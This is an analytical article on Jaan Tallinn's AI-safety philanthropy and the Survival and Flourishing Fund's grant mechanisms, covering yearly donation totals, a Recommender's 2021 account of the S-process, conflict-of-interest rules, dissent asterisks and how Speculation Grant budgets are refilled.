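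The price fell, which reduced the commitment for 2022 to around $18 million, and Tallinn no longer had that reason to count the project. His posts on 2023 and 2024 don't mention the project. It could still appear in his report on 2022 or, without a label, among the donations on his website. If he reported it retroactively, one year's total would include money spent in another year.

### Comparing his totals with SFF's

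Here are Tallinn's totals beside the ones on SFF's homepage, from Longterm Wiki's copy:

| Year | Tallinn's endpoint grants, $ million | SFF's total, $ million | Difference, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.3 | 5 | −0.7 |
| 2021 | 22 | 20 | +2 |
| 2023 | 43.2 | 33 | +10.2 |
| 2024 | 51 | 41 | +10 |

SFF's figure for 2020 is higher than Tallinn's because it includes grants from McCaleb and from SFF's own account. Tallinn made most of his grants that year through SFF's rounds. Whenever SFF's total includes other donors' money, subtracting it from Tallinn's total understates what he gave outside SFF.

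The contrast is much sharper for 2024 if one looks only at SFF's main round. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the fund estimated that the round would distribute $5–15 million. It ended with recommendations of $19.86 million, all from Tallinn. That is still $31 million less than the endpoint grants he reported for the year. A rough breakdown looks like this:

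| Part of Tallinn's 2024 total | $ million |
|---|---|
| SFF's main round | 19.9 |
| Other rounds that SFF announced that year | 4.1 |
| Other grants through SFF, probably mostly from its Initiative Committee | 17 |
| Remainder, apparently outside SFF | 10 |

Tallinn therefore seems to have given more than half of his 2024 donations outside the main round, so that round's list would leave them out. About two thirds of that money still went through SFF.

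Late payments can't explain a gap this large. His 2024 figure would have to include about $31 million of earlier grants. SFF's ordinary rounds in 2023 recommended only $32.7 million, so nearly all of that money would have had to be paid a year late. Tallinn would then have needed another large set of grants to reach the $43.2 million he reported for 2023.

Payment dates make the breakdown inexact, and the errors can go in either direction. The fund expected to announce the 2024 recommendations in September or October and to pay them three weeks to three months later, so some of the money could have arrived in January 2025. Other money was probably paid before 2024, because a Speculation Grant approved too late for one round counts towards the next. An organisation could therefore receive cash in 2023 that was counted in a 2024 recommendation.

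Tallinn said that he had made over $4 million in endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025, "not including 2024 grants that were ...". This suggests that he counts a late payment in the year of the grant. If SFF's homepage counts it in the year of payment, the two totals will differ even when they cover the same grants.

The $10 million remainder for 2024 alone is less certain than it looks, because Tallinn and SFF may count the same grant in different years. Combining 2023 and 2024 reduces this problem. Tallinn reported $94.2 million for the two years, and SFF reported $74 million. Of the $20 million difference, $9.62 million is probably Lightspeed Grants, which SFF's homepage total seems to leave out. That leaves roughly $10 million over the two years, not accounting for grants that only one of them counted in this period.

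The same difficulty will affect any report on 2026. SFF expected to announce its three Theme Rounds in November and to pay the grants by the end of March 2027, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

### After the pledge

In April 2025, Tallinn wrote that his five-year pledge was complete but that his philanthropy would continue. He had already given $4 million that year and had promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. SFF later recommended more than $34 million in that round.

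A search on December 6, 2026 found no report on 2025 and no new pledge. On Tallinn's usual timetable, the report would have appeared in April or May. He introduced each earlier report as a follow-up to the pledge, so he may have felt no need to write another after the pledge ended.

Without a report, SFF's lists are the main evidence of Tallinn's giving, but they can't supply the missing total because they omit whatever he gave elsewhere. From 2026 they also include Moskovitz's money, so the $63.64 million for that year's main round isn't all Tallinn's. SFF separates the two donors within each row, so a reader could add up Tallinn's share of the round. For example, it lists $207,000 from Tallinn and $155,000 from Moskovitz for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing AI from causing extreme suffering.

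Forbes.kz credits Tallinn's Anthropic investment with making him a billionaire, so a new pledge on the old formula would fit his finances less well. The amount pledged would be linked to ether and could fall in a year when his fortune grew. Shares in a private company are also harder to sell than ether, so a large rise in their value doesn't necessarily give him much more cash to donate.

In a comment on the 2024 report, a reader asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for giving away the rest of his money, given how soon he expected powerful AI. He said he did not. He explained that he was very unsure about the timing, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on".

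That answer is hard to reconcile with his explanation of Matching Pledges. Tallinn called them an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". If so many organisations are competing for his money, he could spend more by funding more of them. Perhaps he thinks most of the unfunded applications are too weak, or perhaps evaluation is the bottleneck, as his 2022 remark about the limits of the S-process implied. The second explanation is less convincing now that a single round has produced over $60 million in recommended grants.

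### His donations page and his priorities

Tallinn's website has a philanthropy page with his policies, the pledge and the yearly results. It also lists his donations by date. This list is separate from SFF's lists and can include grants that never went through the fund. A reader of the 2023 report posted a list of that year's ten largest donations because the page has no way to sort them.

SFF also directs applicants to Tallinn's statement of priorities. In the second half of 2021, the announcement quoted in *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* described this statement as a guide to what the round's largest donor was "more interested in funding". The announcements for 2024 and 2026 present his priorities as guidance for the whole round.

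His replies to readers are less systematic but sometimes include reasons. In 2021, someone asked whether he had lost interest in longevity research, since he had once supported the Longevity Research Institute through SFF. Tallinn replied that he had always considered extending human lives less important than "civilisation's life extension", by which he meant reducing existential risk. He was happy to fund both, partly because they don't compete much for talented people. He believed the institute hadn't applied to the more recent rounds.

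An organisation that disappears from the grant lists may therefore have stopped applying rather than fallen out of favour.

Another reader asked whether open-source software might help people do harm. Tallinn agreed that this was a concern but said it applied to nearly all attempts to improve the long-term future. Such projects aim at effects several steps away, and an unexpected side effect at any step could outweigh the benefit.

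He returned to this uncertainty under the 2023 report, where a reader suggested promoting a certain kind of fiction among policymakers. Tallinn said he was confident that the idea would do more good than harm, which he called surprisingly rare. But he thought the top priority was to "(quickly!) slow down the extinction race", meaning the competition to build more powerful AI. Slowing that race would leave time for projects that take longer.

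By December 2026 Tallinn wanted the training of new models to stop altogether. According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), he also saw it as a step in the right direction when the Trump administration blocked the release of an advanced model from Anthropic, the company that had made him rich.

Over these five years, Tallinn's public emphasis moved from existential risk in general to slowing AI, and then to halting further training. The evidence is thin and consists mostly of short answers to whatever people happened to ask. His ranking of priorities may have changed less than his sense of urgency, since he already put the survival of civilisation first in 2021.

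Tallinn has also responded to critics who ask why someone with these fears invests in AI companies. He rejects the suggestion that AI would have developed much more slowly without his money. But he has conceded that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which evaluates a choice as if everyone who reasons the same way will make it too. Staying out might matter if every worried investor did it, even though one investor alone changes little. He said he was open to improving his policy.

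Tallinn gave a more practical reason when someone asked under the 2024 report why a European donor spends so much in the United States. He said that the country had more options. He added that when he first became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew about the subject, apart from a few people in Oxford, was in the San Francisco Bay Area, so he found his collaborators there.

Tallinn's priorities don't directly determine the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its Funders' priorities play a "guiding role", but evaluators can and sometimes do support work outside them. The Speculators also weigh Tallinn's priorities against SFF's mission and their own judgement. He influences grants more directly by helping to choose the Recommenders, setting his curves for them and adjusting the final amounts.

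The 2026 Theme Rounds include causes far from AI, Tallinn's best-known concern. While he was calling for a halt to AI training, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was preparing to distribute $6–12 million of his money for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. SFF attributes the reasoning to the rounds' organisers, who wanted to support work that earlier rounds might have neglected. Some of their reasons concern AI. They hope, for instance, that improving human intelligence will help people keep pace with machines, and that treating animals better now will influence the values people build into AI systems. But they also invited climate and animal applications unrelated to AI.

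## 2021: a Recommender describes a round from the inside

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer known at the time for his posts on Covid-19, served as a Recommender in SFF's second round of 2021. That December he published a long account of how he and his colleagues had allocated $9.6 million. He described the meetings, the rules on conflicts of interest and the behaviour the process rewards in applicants. He also gave his reasons for supporting or opposing particular grants. SFF's lists and Tallinn's yearly reports contain almost none of this.

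Mowshowitz wrote as a critic who says he is not an effective altruist and deeply disagrees with the movement's ideas and central organisations. SFF has no formal link to the movement, but he thought the movement had largely captured the round. He described a single round and warned readers that he hadn't labelled all his opinions as opinions. A reader caught a typo that reversed the meaning of a sentence about whether some projects would do harm. His account of the rules is the most reliable part, because SFF's own pages confirm some of it, but what he says about his colleagues' thinking is harder to check because three of them are anonymous.

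### The people and the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names three of the six Recommenders: Mowshowitz, Oliver Habryka and Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher. The Recommenders advised Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and a new Funder, The Casey and Family Foundation.

Tallinn chose the six Recommenders by asking people he considered good candidates whether they wanted to take part, then picking the final group using some rules of thumb and an element of chance. He wanted varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning Recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) also lists Habryka, so he was a returning Recommender.

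The grant list has 19 rows, covers 17 organisations and totals $9,609,000, of which Tallinn gave $8.86 million. Unusually, the total fell within SFF's forecast, which was $8–12 million according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*.

Mowshowitz also gave a rough idea of how unequally the Funders trusted the Recommenders, which the announcement leaves out. Excluding money that Recommenders chose to return, the one who directed the most directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least. With six Recommenders and $9.6 million, the largest share must have been roughly $1.7 million to $2.7 million, assuming the Funders made no big changes at the end.

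Mowshowitz's evidence that effective altruism had captured the round was that most of the money went to applications with the movement's branding in their titles. The grant list barely supports this. Organisations whose receiving charity had "effective altruism" in its name got $4.81 million, or 50.1% of the total. Mowshowitz also counted Lightcone Infrastructure, then hosted by the Center for Applied Rationality, which raises the share to 59%. However, the titles combined the name of the project with the name of its fiscal sponsor, so the share partly reflects who handled the grants, not only who did the work. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for instance, is included because the Centre for Effective Altruism received its money.

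### From applications to final numbers

Applications closed on August 23, 2021, and SFF planned to pay the grants at the end of November. Between those dates, the Recommenders went through these stages:

1. They looked over the list of applicants and declared any conflicts of interest.
2. At the first meeting, they voted on those conflicts, went through the timetable and said which applicants they wanted to investigate.
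3. Each of them made a first pass through the applications and entered a curve for each applicant.
4. They did further research, interviewed some applicants and talked to one another outside the meetings.
5. At the second meeting, they voted on which discussions would be most useful. The software helped by highlighting where their numbers disagreed.
6. An optional third meeting continued these discussions.
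7. At the last meeting, they concentrated on questions that could still change a grant. Their numbers became final at the end.

The Funders then decided how much money to send through each Recommender, and the software calculated the grants.

The list of applicants included an imaginary one called "hold". Money allocated to it went back to the Funders for later rounds. Recommenders drew a curve for "hold" as they did for every other applicant, so a real applicant could get a Recommender's money only while that Recommender thought giving it another dollar was more valuable than saving the dollar.

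Tallinn was available to explain what he wanted from the round, but the Recommenders still had to decide how much to rely on his values and how much on their own. Mowshowitz thought the Funders wanted some of both.

Each meeting lasted for hours, and the reading took many more, but Mowshowitz considered this far too little for the sums involved. Usually only one person investigated an applicant, and only briefly, while many applicants got no investigation at all. He wrote that some received six- or seven-figure grants with "remarkably little backing those decisions up". A large grant from a panel of six could therefore rest on a few hours of one person's work and the others' existing beliefs. He suggested hiring assistants to research every applicant in advance, check facts and question the Recommenders' notes, but worried that this might favour applicants whose work an assistant could easily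 assess.

### Conflicts of interest

A Recommender with a conflict of interest could not fund the applicant concerned or join discussions about it, except to answer questions. The six voted on which declared ties counted as conflicts, and voted again if a new one came up.

Mowshowitz recused himself from evaluating two applicants, the Median Foundation and Lightcone. He thought the first recusal was clearly necessary but gave no details. He recused himself from Lightcone because he often wrote on LessWrong and had a close friend on the team. He was unsure at first whether this was needed, but later thought it was right because Lightcone planned to make life easier for people like him.

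He thought such exclusions mattered less than one might expect, because an applicant needs only one keen supporter and a colleague can often take over. But he believed his own exclusion had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. Both can be true if the excluded person was unusually keen or had money left over.

The rule also lets a conflicted Recommender help an applicant indirectly. If the Recommender funds a different applicant that a colleague favours, the colleague has more money left for the one the Recommender isn't allowed to fund. Mowshowitz doesn't suggest that anyone did this, and it would be hard to detect.

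Habryka had ties to two of the recipients. Lightcone, which he now heads, got $880,000. The Long-Term Future Fund got $1,417,000, the largest grant of the round. Habryka wrote that fund's grant report, *July 2021*, with Bergal and other colleagues. *July 2021* also acknowledges $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF. Under the rules Mowshowitz describes, Habryka should have declared both ties and let his colleagues vote on them. However, the grant list has no column for exclusions, and Mowshowitz reports only his own.

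### What the process rewards in applicants

Mowshowitz listed ten things that would get an organisation more money, and stressed that he didn't want applicants to do them all. The table combines some of them and gives the feature of the process that explains each.

| What helps an applicant | Feature that produces it |
|---|---|
| Applying at all | Applying costs little, and the Recommenders had more money than good uses for it |
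| Asking for a lot, with a believable plan to spend it | Recommenders must enter the amount at which another dollar is worth nothing |
| Telling a familiar story of impact | Recommenders have little time to understand an unusual one |
| Seeming competent and committed to the cause | Recommenders filter out weak applicants instead of searching for the best |
| Knowing insiders | Recommenders rely on people they know and on impressions they already have |
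| Avoiding obvious risks and bad associations | Colleagues discuss their objections and often defer to one another |
| Not being caught lying | Recommenders check some claims and share what they find |

The reward for large requests follows from the mathematics. With a straight-line curve, a Recommender goes on funding an applicant until the next dollar would be more valuable elsewhere. If the value elsewhere is c, the applicant receives

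grant = L × (1 − c/v)

where v is again the value of the first dollar and L the point at which the curve reaches zero. Suppose a Recommender enters v = 8 and L = $200,000. The table shows what happens if the applicant then persuades the Recommender to double one of those numbers.

| | Grant if c = 4 | Grant if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $100,000 | $175,000 |
| First dollar is worth twice as much | $150,000 | $187,500 |
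| Applicant can use twice as much money | $200,000 | $350,000 |

Doubling L always doubles the grant, but doubling v increases it by less than that whenever c is below two thirds of v, and barely changes it when c is very low.

Mowshowitz thought c was low in this round. He believed that any one of the six Recommenders, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each found different applicants worthwhile. He wrote that in this situation the test was mostly pass or fail, and an applicant's apparent capacity to spend could matter more than anyone's excitement. This qualifies SFF's statement that the process favours whatever at least one Recommender is excited to fund, since one person's mild approval is enough when money is plentiful.

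Recommenders could resist by ignoring the request and setting L themselves, or by bending the curve so that it fell sharply at the right amount. Mowshowitz thought few of them adjusted enough. Bending the curve far enough to produce a chosen sum also felt like a trick to him, because the curve no longer described what he believed about the applicant.

He saw the effect in his own decisions. The Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians, applied late, when the Recommenders were free to ignore it. He was excited by its work and mathematical skill, and it got $450,000. Afterwards he regretted not giving it more, and blamed the default curve and the institute's reasonable request. He reported in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024) that by 2024 a new way of entering curves had weakened this incentive, but many applicants were following the advice implied by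 his earlier post.

The preference for a familiar story probably begins with the application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) asked for a plan for impact in one to three sentences and up to three links that evaluators would find "legibly impressive". Applicants also attached a longer document, but a hurried reader would start with the short answers. Mowshowitz's example of an easy story was a group that writes AI policy papers explaining that safe behaviour is good but expensive. He wrote that people accepted that this did something, without asking much about what. It is harder to make the case for an ambitious project that will probably fail, because there are no small successes to point to.

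Connections help applicants hear about the fund and know what to write, and they let Recommenders judge applicants quickly or ask a trusted friend about them. Mowshowitz said that a credible link to effective altruism also made people comfortable and got applicants the benefit of the doubt. The shortage of time explains most of this, but the choice of Recommenders matters too, since by his account most of the other Recommenders thought in the movement's terms.

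### Objections and the missing veto

The algorithm doesn't account for objections, so Recommenders had to raise them in the discussions. Mowshowitz recalled several organisations that someone had planned to fund until others called them harmful, and many of these received nothing. The final amounts therefore reflected the group's opinion more than the algorithm alone would suggest.

In the first half of 2021, each Recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant. The six Recommenders in the second half voted unanimously to give up this veto. Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to use it against one grant, and against two others that nearly went through. Anyone who had a veto and didn't use it would also have seemed to approve of every grant on the list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement for the round no longer mentions a veto, which fits his account. He also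 mentions an "ultimatum" for extreme cases, which nobody used, but doesn't explain it.

He proposed letting Recommenders enter negative numbers, visible to their colleagues, to show that they expected harm. He also wanted the process to begin by funding any organisation that most Recommenders would fund if they controlled all the money. This would remove much of the temptation to leave a popular applicant to someone else. In the earlier example, the process would fund Cedar first, because Rana and Tom would each fund it if deciding alone. They would still need a rule for the amount, since Rana would give Cedar $20,000 and Tom $30,000.

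Mowshowitz said Recommenders had many opportunities for that kind of strategy, especially near the end, when they could see how changing their numbers would move the money. He tried not to take advantage of these opportunities and believed his colleagues did the same. He knew much less about their behavior than his own, but a Recommender who was obviously manipulating the process risked getting a smaller share of the money and not being invited back.

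He also thought everyone's scores were too close together. An honest estimate of impact would make some applicants tens or hundreds of times as valuable as others, but nobody entered differences of that size. If Rana valued Atlas's first dollar at 100 times anyone else's, her straight-line curve would give Atlas 99% of what it could use before giving anything to another applicant. By scoring applicants closer together, the Recommenders spread the money more widely than such beliefs would justify.

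### Reasons for particular decisions

The grant list shows $979,000 to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) for general support. In the first round of 2021, $175,000 was recommended. Mowshowitz thought that hardly anyone else was preparing to feed people after a nuclear war, and that ALLFED's focus on cheap, practical food sources made it more useful than academic work on the subject. He roughly calculated that funding ALLFED was a very good investment even if its chance of success was small.

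Mowshowitz's colleagues questioned whether ALLFED could grow beyond its founder, whether professionals should take over, whether its technology would work, and whether its claims of impact were honest. He tried to find someone who could assess the technology, but got little help and relied mainly on his general impression. He and perhaps others also considered a "hindsight grant", a reward for having started the field. The Recommenders disagreed about how much money ALLFED could use, and it got the highest of their figures. He believed the concern about honesty had probably reduced the grant.

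Ought, a non-profit building AI research tools, received $542,000 despite his early suspicion that it was doing harm. It used GPT-3, an early large language model, to help with tasks such as generating questions and classifying data. He feared that this would speed up routine papers much more than original thinking. Colleagues who knew the team trusted it, and he eventually judged the expected effect to be positive, though he said he wouldn't be surprised if it was harmful. He stopped trying to prevent the grant, and he stopped investigating because he knew he would never be keen enough to fund Ought himself. The list of grants doesn't show that one of the six Recommenders came close to opposing this one.

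Mowshowitz also explained why he rejected the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own laws. It had received a recommendation of $137,000 in the first half of the year but doesn't appear in the second list. He asked whether its cities would allow things that rich countries forbid, such as challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. The institute told him that this wasn't its aim. He admired the honesty but concluded that its work didn't serve the round's purpose. His account explains only his own decision, and any of the other five Recommenders could have funded the institute.

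He considered only one funded organisation actively harmful, the AI Objectives Institute, which received $485,000. He believed the institute wanted to put AI under democratic control and use AI to enforce a political agenda. He objected to anyone using AI in this way, and to this particular agenda. Some colleagues worried instead that the institute's politics would damage the reputation of AI safety.

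The application form had already asked for separate permissions to reveal publicly that an organisation had applied, to share evaluators' numerical scores and to share their written evaluations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund told applicants that broader permission might make some reviewers more favourable. Even with permission, someone still had to spend time writing the grant rationales and accept the arguments that followed.

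### What applicants and other readers replied

According to Mowshowitz, ALLFED had averaged several estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war, ignoring that each peaceful year is evidence for the lower estimates, and had not corrected the mistake after someone pointed it out. ALLFED challenged this complaint about its honesty.

A reader illustrated the problem with a yearly risk of war that is equally likely to be 20% or 1%. Applying the average, 10.5%, for ten years gives a 67% chance of war, but the correct figure is 49%. (The reader's own answer, 45%, comes from a misplaced bracket.) The correct figure is lower than 67% because ten years without war would reduce the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 11%.

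ALLFED first replied that this wasn't a mistake. It said its estimate came from a study that had already accounted for the absence of accidental nuclear war, so adjusting again would count the same evidence twice. It also argued that its main conclusion would hold even if the risk were much lower. David Denkenberger of ALLFED then spent several hours on the phone with Mowshowitz, after which ALLFED updated its model to lower the yearly risk for future years. Mowshowitz accepted the correction, concluded that ALLFED had misunderstood the error, and had no worries about its good faith. His published explanation led to the correction and cleared up a suspicion that had probably cost ALLFED money, but the grant had already been decided.

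The dispute with the AI Objectives Institute was less fully resolved. A co-founder said the group was trying hard to avoid a political agenda but had probably explained itself badly, with early writing that put too much weight on market failures and too little on the harm government intervention can do. Mowshowitz offered to talk, but said that if the institute had no agenda, its publications were highly misleading. He also thought he and the institute disagreed about more than politics.

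Another reader objected to phrases such as "deeply, deeply wrong", arguing that they make it hard to remember that the same post calls effective altruism unusually good. Mowshowitz defended the wording, saying he meant that parts of the movement were mistaken. He compared this to admiring American football while thinking the league handles concussions badly. When a student asked for his main disagreements with the movement, he said he had deliberately left out the details so that readers would draw their own conclusions from what he reported.

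The Recommender had urged deep scepticism towards people who think the best use of money is to support people like themselves, and a reader asked him why that didn't apply to his own favourite, Lightcone. Nobody answered the question in the thread, though his post does tell readers not to treat him as objective about Lightcone.

Readers also complained that he had named the AI Objectives Institute without linking to it, which left them to work out what it did. He replied that even critical attention is valuable to a charity. For that reason, he had left several rejected applicants unnamed and would not have named the institute if it had received no money.

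## 2022 to 2023: marks of dissent and grants decided outside the rounds

The 2021 grant list does not show Mowshowitz's objection to the AI Objectives Institute. In the next round, SFF began putting an asterisk beside any recommendation that a Recommender publicly opposed. The same year, it gave about 20 people budgets to approve grants on their own, without waiting for a round.

SFF held two rounds in each of these years, which it labels H1 and H2 for the halves of the year:

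| Round | Funders | Recommenders | Total, $ million | Largest recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-H1 | Tallinn | 5 | 8.1 | Redwood Research, $1,274,000 |
| 2022-H2 | Tallinn | 6 | 10 | Alignment Research Center, $2,179,000 |
| 2023-H1 | Tallinn, Future of Life Institute | 6 | 21 | Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, $3,247,000 |
| 2023-H2 | Tallinn, Future of Life Institute | 6 | 21.3 | Center for AI Safety, $893,000 |

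The last total includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants. The S-process itself recommended only $9.16 million in that round. The round was also the first to accept applications from companies, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023).

The table in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) has no column for the donor, although the Future of Life Institute had just joined Tallinn as a Funder, so readers can't tell which of them paid for any of the $21 million. SFF listed the donors separately again in the next round, when the institute supported four organisations with about $1.5 million.

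### Asterisks for objections

The first asterisk appears in the 2022-H1 list, beside $100,000 for the Earth Law Center. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explained that the asterisk marked "controversial" grants, those that at least one Recommender wanted to disendorse in public. It lets readers see both the grant and the objection, neither of which they saw under the old veto.

SFF reported no asterisks in the next three rounds. In 2024 it divided the Recommenders into three Tracks (Main, Freedom and Fairness) and began showing how much each Track recommended. The table below lists the marked recommendations through 2025.

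| Round | Organisation | Asterisks | Amount | Source of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-H1 | Earth Law Center | 1 | $100,000 | Not shown |
| 2024 | Charter Cities Institute | 2 | $119,000 | Freedom Track |
| 2025 | Ovelle Bio | 2 | $667,000 | Main Track $559,000; Synthetic Mean Recommender $108,000 |
| 2025 | Zig Zag Technology | 1 | $30,000 | Freedom Track |

Only three of the 168 rows in the 2024 and 2025 tables have a mark. A mark shows that somebody objected, but not who or why. The number of objectors is also vague, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund says that two asterisks mean two or more. Ovelle Bio, a company, could have had two opponents among the twelve Recommenders or many more, but it still received one of the larger recommendations of the round.

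An asterisk reflects the opinions of one panel, so an organisation can be marked in one round and not in another. The Charter Cities Institute received unmarked recommendations of $261,000 in 2022-H1 and $315,000 in 2023-H1, before its two asterisks in 2024. The Earth Law Center's second recommendation, of $24,000 in 2023-H2, was also unmarked. The new Recommenders may have had different views or learned something new.

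The marks also undercount objections, because they show only those that failed to stop a grant. If colleagues talk an applicant's supporters out of funding it, as happened in 2021, the applicant has no row to mark. The asterisks are also easy to miss, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund leaves them out of the cumulative list on its homepage. The 2026 entries there have no asterisks, but neither do the entries for Ovelle Bio and the Charter Cities Institute, so the missing asterisks aren't evidence that everyone agreed on the 2026 grants.

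### How a Speculation Grant works

The first Speculators were volunteers with a combined budget of about $4 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025 there were about 40, with about $20 million. Tallinn provides all the money. The fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* names 18 of the Speculators, including Critch and Habryka, who designed the system; Mowshowitz; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk.

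A grant goes through these steps:

1. An organisation submits SFF's ordinary application, which also serves as its request for a Speculation Grant.
2. A Speculator approves an amount and tells the other Speculators. Nobody else has to agree, and the decision can take as little as a week.
3. SFF makes the grant and subtracts it from that Speculator's budget.
4. The Recommenders evaluate the application in the next round.
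5. SFF subtracts the Speculation Grant from the round's recommendation and recommends that Tallinn pay any remainder.
6. SFF refills the Speculator's budget by an amount that depends on how much the Recommenders valued the grant.

If the Speculation Grant is Y and the later recommendation is Z, the formula for the fifth step is

further payment = max(0, Z − Y)

An organisation keeps its Speculation Grant even if the Recommenders think it was too large. The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University received a Speculation Grant of $480,000. Its recommendation in the 2024 round was only $32,000: $4,000 from the Main Track, $8,000 from the Fairness Track and $20,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The lab kept the full $480,000, 15 times the recommended amount, and was due no further payment.

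Seven organisations in the 2024 table had Speculation Grants larger than their recommendations. The excess totalled $0.85 million, more than half of it for the Australian lab. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had a Speculation Grant of $260,000 and a recommendation of $53,000. In 2025 it had another grant of $235,000, and its recommendation was $85,000. The first panel's low valuation evidently didn't deter the Speculators from supporting it again.

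SFF's homepage treats these cases inconsistently. For 2024, it lists the larger of the two figures, so the Australian lab appears with $480,000 and the $32,000 is omitted. For 2025, it lists the recommendation, so the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute appears with $85,000, although its Speculation Grant was $235,000. Only the round announcements show both figures.

### How Speculators regain their budgets

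SFF explains the last step with an imaginary Speculator called Alice, who starts with a budget of $200,000. The budget is a spreadsheet entry that shows how far SFF plans to follow her advice, and she never receives the money. She approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000 and an "impact future", a claim to more budget whose value depends on the next round.

After that round, SFF calculates the value of the claim. The most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round counts as 1, and every other dollar counts as some fraction of that. The Recommenders' curves might value the Beta Institute's $50,000 at 33,000 of these units. Tallinn then chooses a total amount for refilling budgets, and SFF divides it among the Speculation Grants in proportion to their value:

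refill = Tallinn's total × (value of this grant ÷ value of all the Speculation Grants)

In SFF's example, Tallinn's total is three times the combined value of the grants. Alice therefore gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, which brings her budget to $249,000. At that rate, she gains if the average dollar she gives is worth more than a third of the best dollar in the round. The Speculators compete for a fixed total, so Alice's refill shrinks if the others make better grants. The programme as a whole grows when Tallinn's total exceeds what the Speculators spent.

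SFF hasn't published any actual refills. If the Australian lab's grant had counted only for the $32,000 that the round recommended, and the multiplier had been 3, the refill would have been at most $96,000, a fifth of the $480,000 cost. Several people may have shared that loss, because the cost was more than the $400,000 that SFF describes as a typical budget.

The method favours small grants to popular applicants. Suppose an applicant's first dollar is worth 1 and the value of each further dollar falls linearly to zero at $400,000. The first $10,000 is then worth an average of 0.99 per dollar, and the first $200,000 an average of 0.75. A Speculator who gives $10,000 to each of 20 such applicants therefore earns a larger refill than one who gives $200,000 to a single applicant.

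It also does little to discourage dangerous grants. The curves stop at zero, so a Speculator loses no more budget on a grant that the Recommenders consider harmful than on one they consider useless. A Speculator who cared only about their budget could gamble on a project with a small chance of being the best in the round and a larger chance of doing damage. SFF lets Speculators ignore these incentives and support work that the Recommenders are unlikely to value.

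Many Speculators also serve as Recommenders, including at least five of the nine named Recommenders in 2025. When SFF values a Speculator's own grant, it leaves out that person's numbers, but they may still have influenced their colleagues' numbers during the discussions.

### From early money to entry ticket

In 2022 a Speculation Grant was optional. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) offered it to organisations that applied at least a week before the deadline, and limited each Speculator's approval to $200,000. By 2024 only applicants with a Speculation Grant were guaranteed an evaluation. The grant lists show the effect of this change. This table omits late 2023 because SFF's list for that round also includes Lightspeed Grants.

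| Round | Rows in the grant list | Rows with a Speculation Grant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-H1 | 32 | 9 | 28% |
| 2022-H2 | 28 | 6 | 21% |
| 2023-H1 | 30 | 11 | 37% |
| 2024 | 80 | 71 | 89% |
| 2025 | 88 | 82 | 93% |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. That figure must refer to the rounds since the rule changed, because most of the successful applicants in 2022 and early 2023 didn't have one.

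SFF doesn't explain the change, but it says Recommenders' time is limited. About 40 Speculators can review more applications than a panel of 12, and they have a reason to choose well because their budgets depend on the panel's opinion. Most of their grants now serve more to get applications before the panel than to provide emergency money. Of the 71 grants in the 2024 table, 42 were for $20,000 or less. In 2026 the Speculators also had to choose whether an application should go to the main round or a Theme Round, and they could overrule the applicant's choice.

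An applicant can therefore fail because no Speculator was interested, unless a Recommender makes a rare exception. The public sees nothing of this stage because SFF doesn't publish the names of unsuccessful applicants.

The seven organisations with excess payments in 2024 account for the whole $0.85 million that SFF reported, so that total leaves out any organisation that received a Speculation Grant and then no recommendation. There were almost certainly some. SFF's separate list from 2022 shows that this happens. It has 24 grants worth $1.7 million, and the largest, $250,000 to Silent Cry, Inc., appears in neither of that year's round announcements. The list is also incomplete, since it omits a $400,000 Speculation Grant to Lightcone that appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022).

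For most Speculation Grants, the public can find the amount but not who approved the grant or why. The approver's name matters most when a Speculator runs the organisation that received the grant. The 2024 table lists a $420,000 Speculation Grant to Lightcone, whose head, Habryka, is a Speculator. Another Speculator may well have approved it, but SFF's public description of the programme doesn't say whether Speculators may fund their own organisations.

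### Lightspeed Grants

Lightspeed Grants ran at the same time as SFF's 2023-H2 round, with different Recommenders but with Tallinn again the largest Funder. It adopted SFF's Speculation Grant for urgent cases. Applicants who needed an answer in less than 60 days could ask for a "venture grant", which SFF's Speculators could approve immediately from their existing budgets. *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th* explains that Lightspeed's evaluators then judged these grants and adjusted the Speculators' budgets accordingly.

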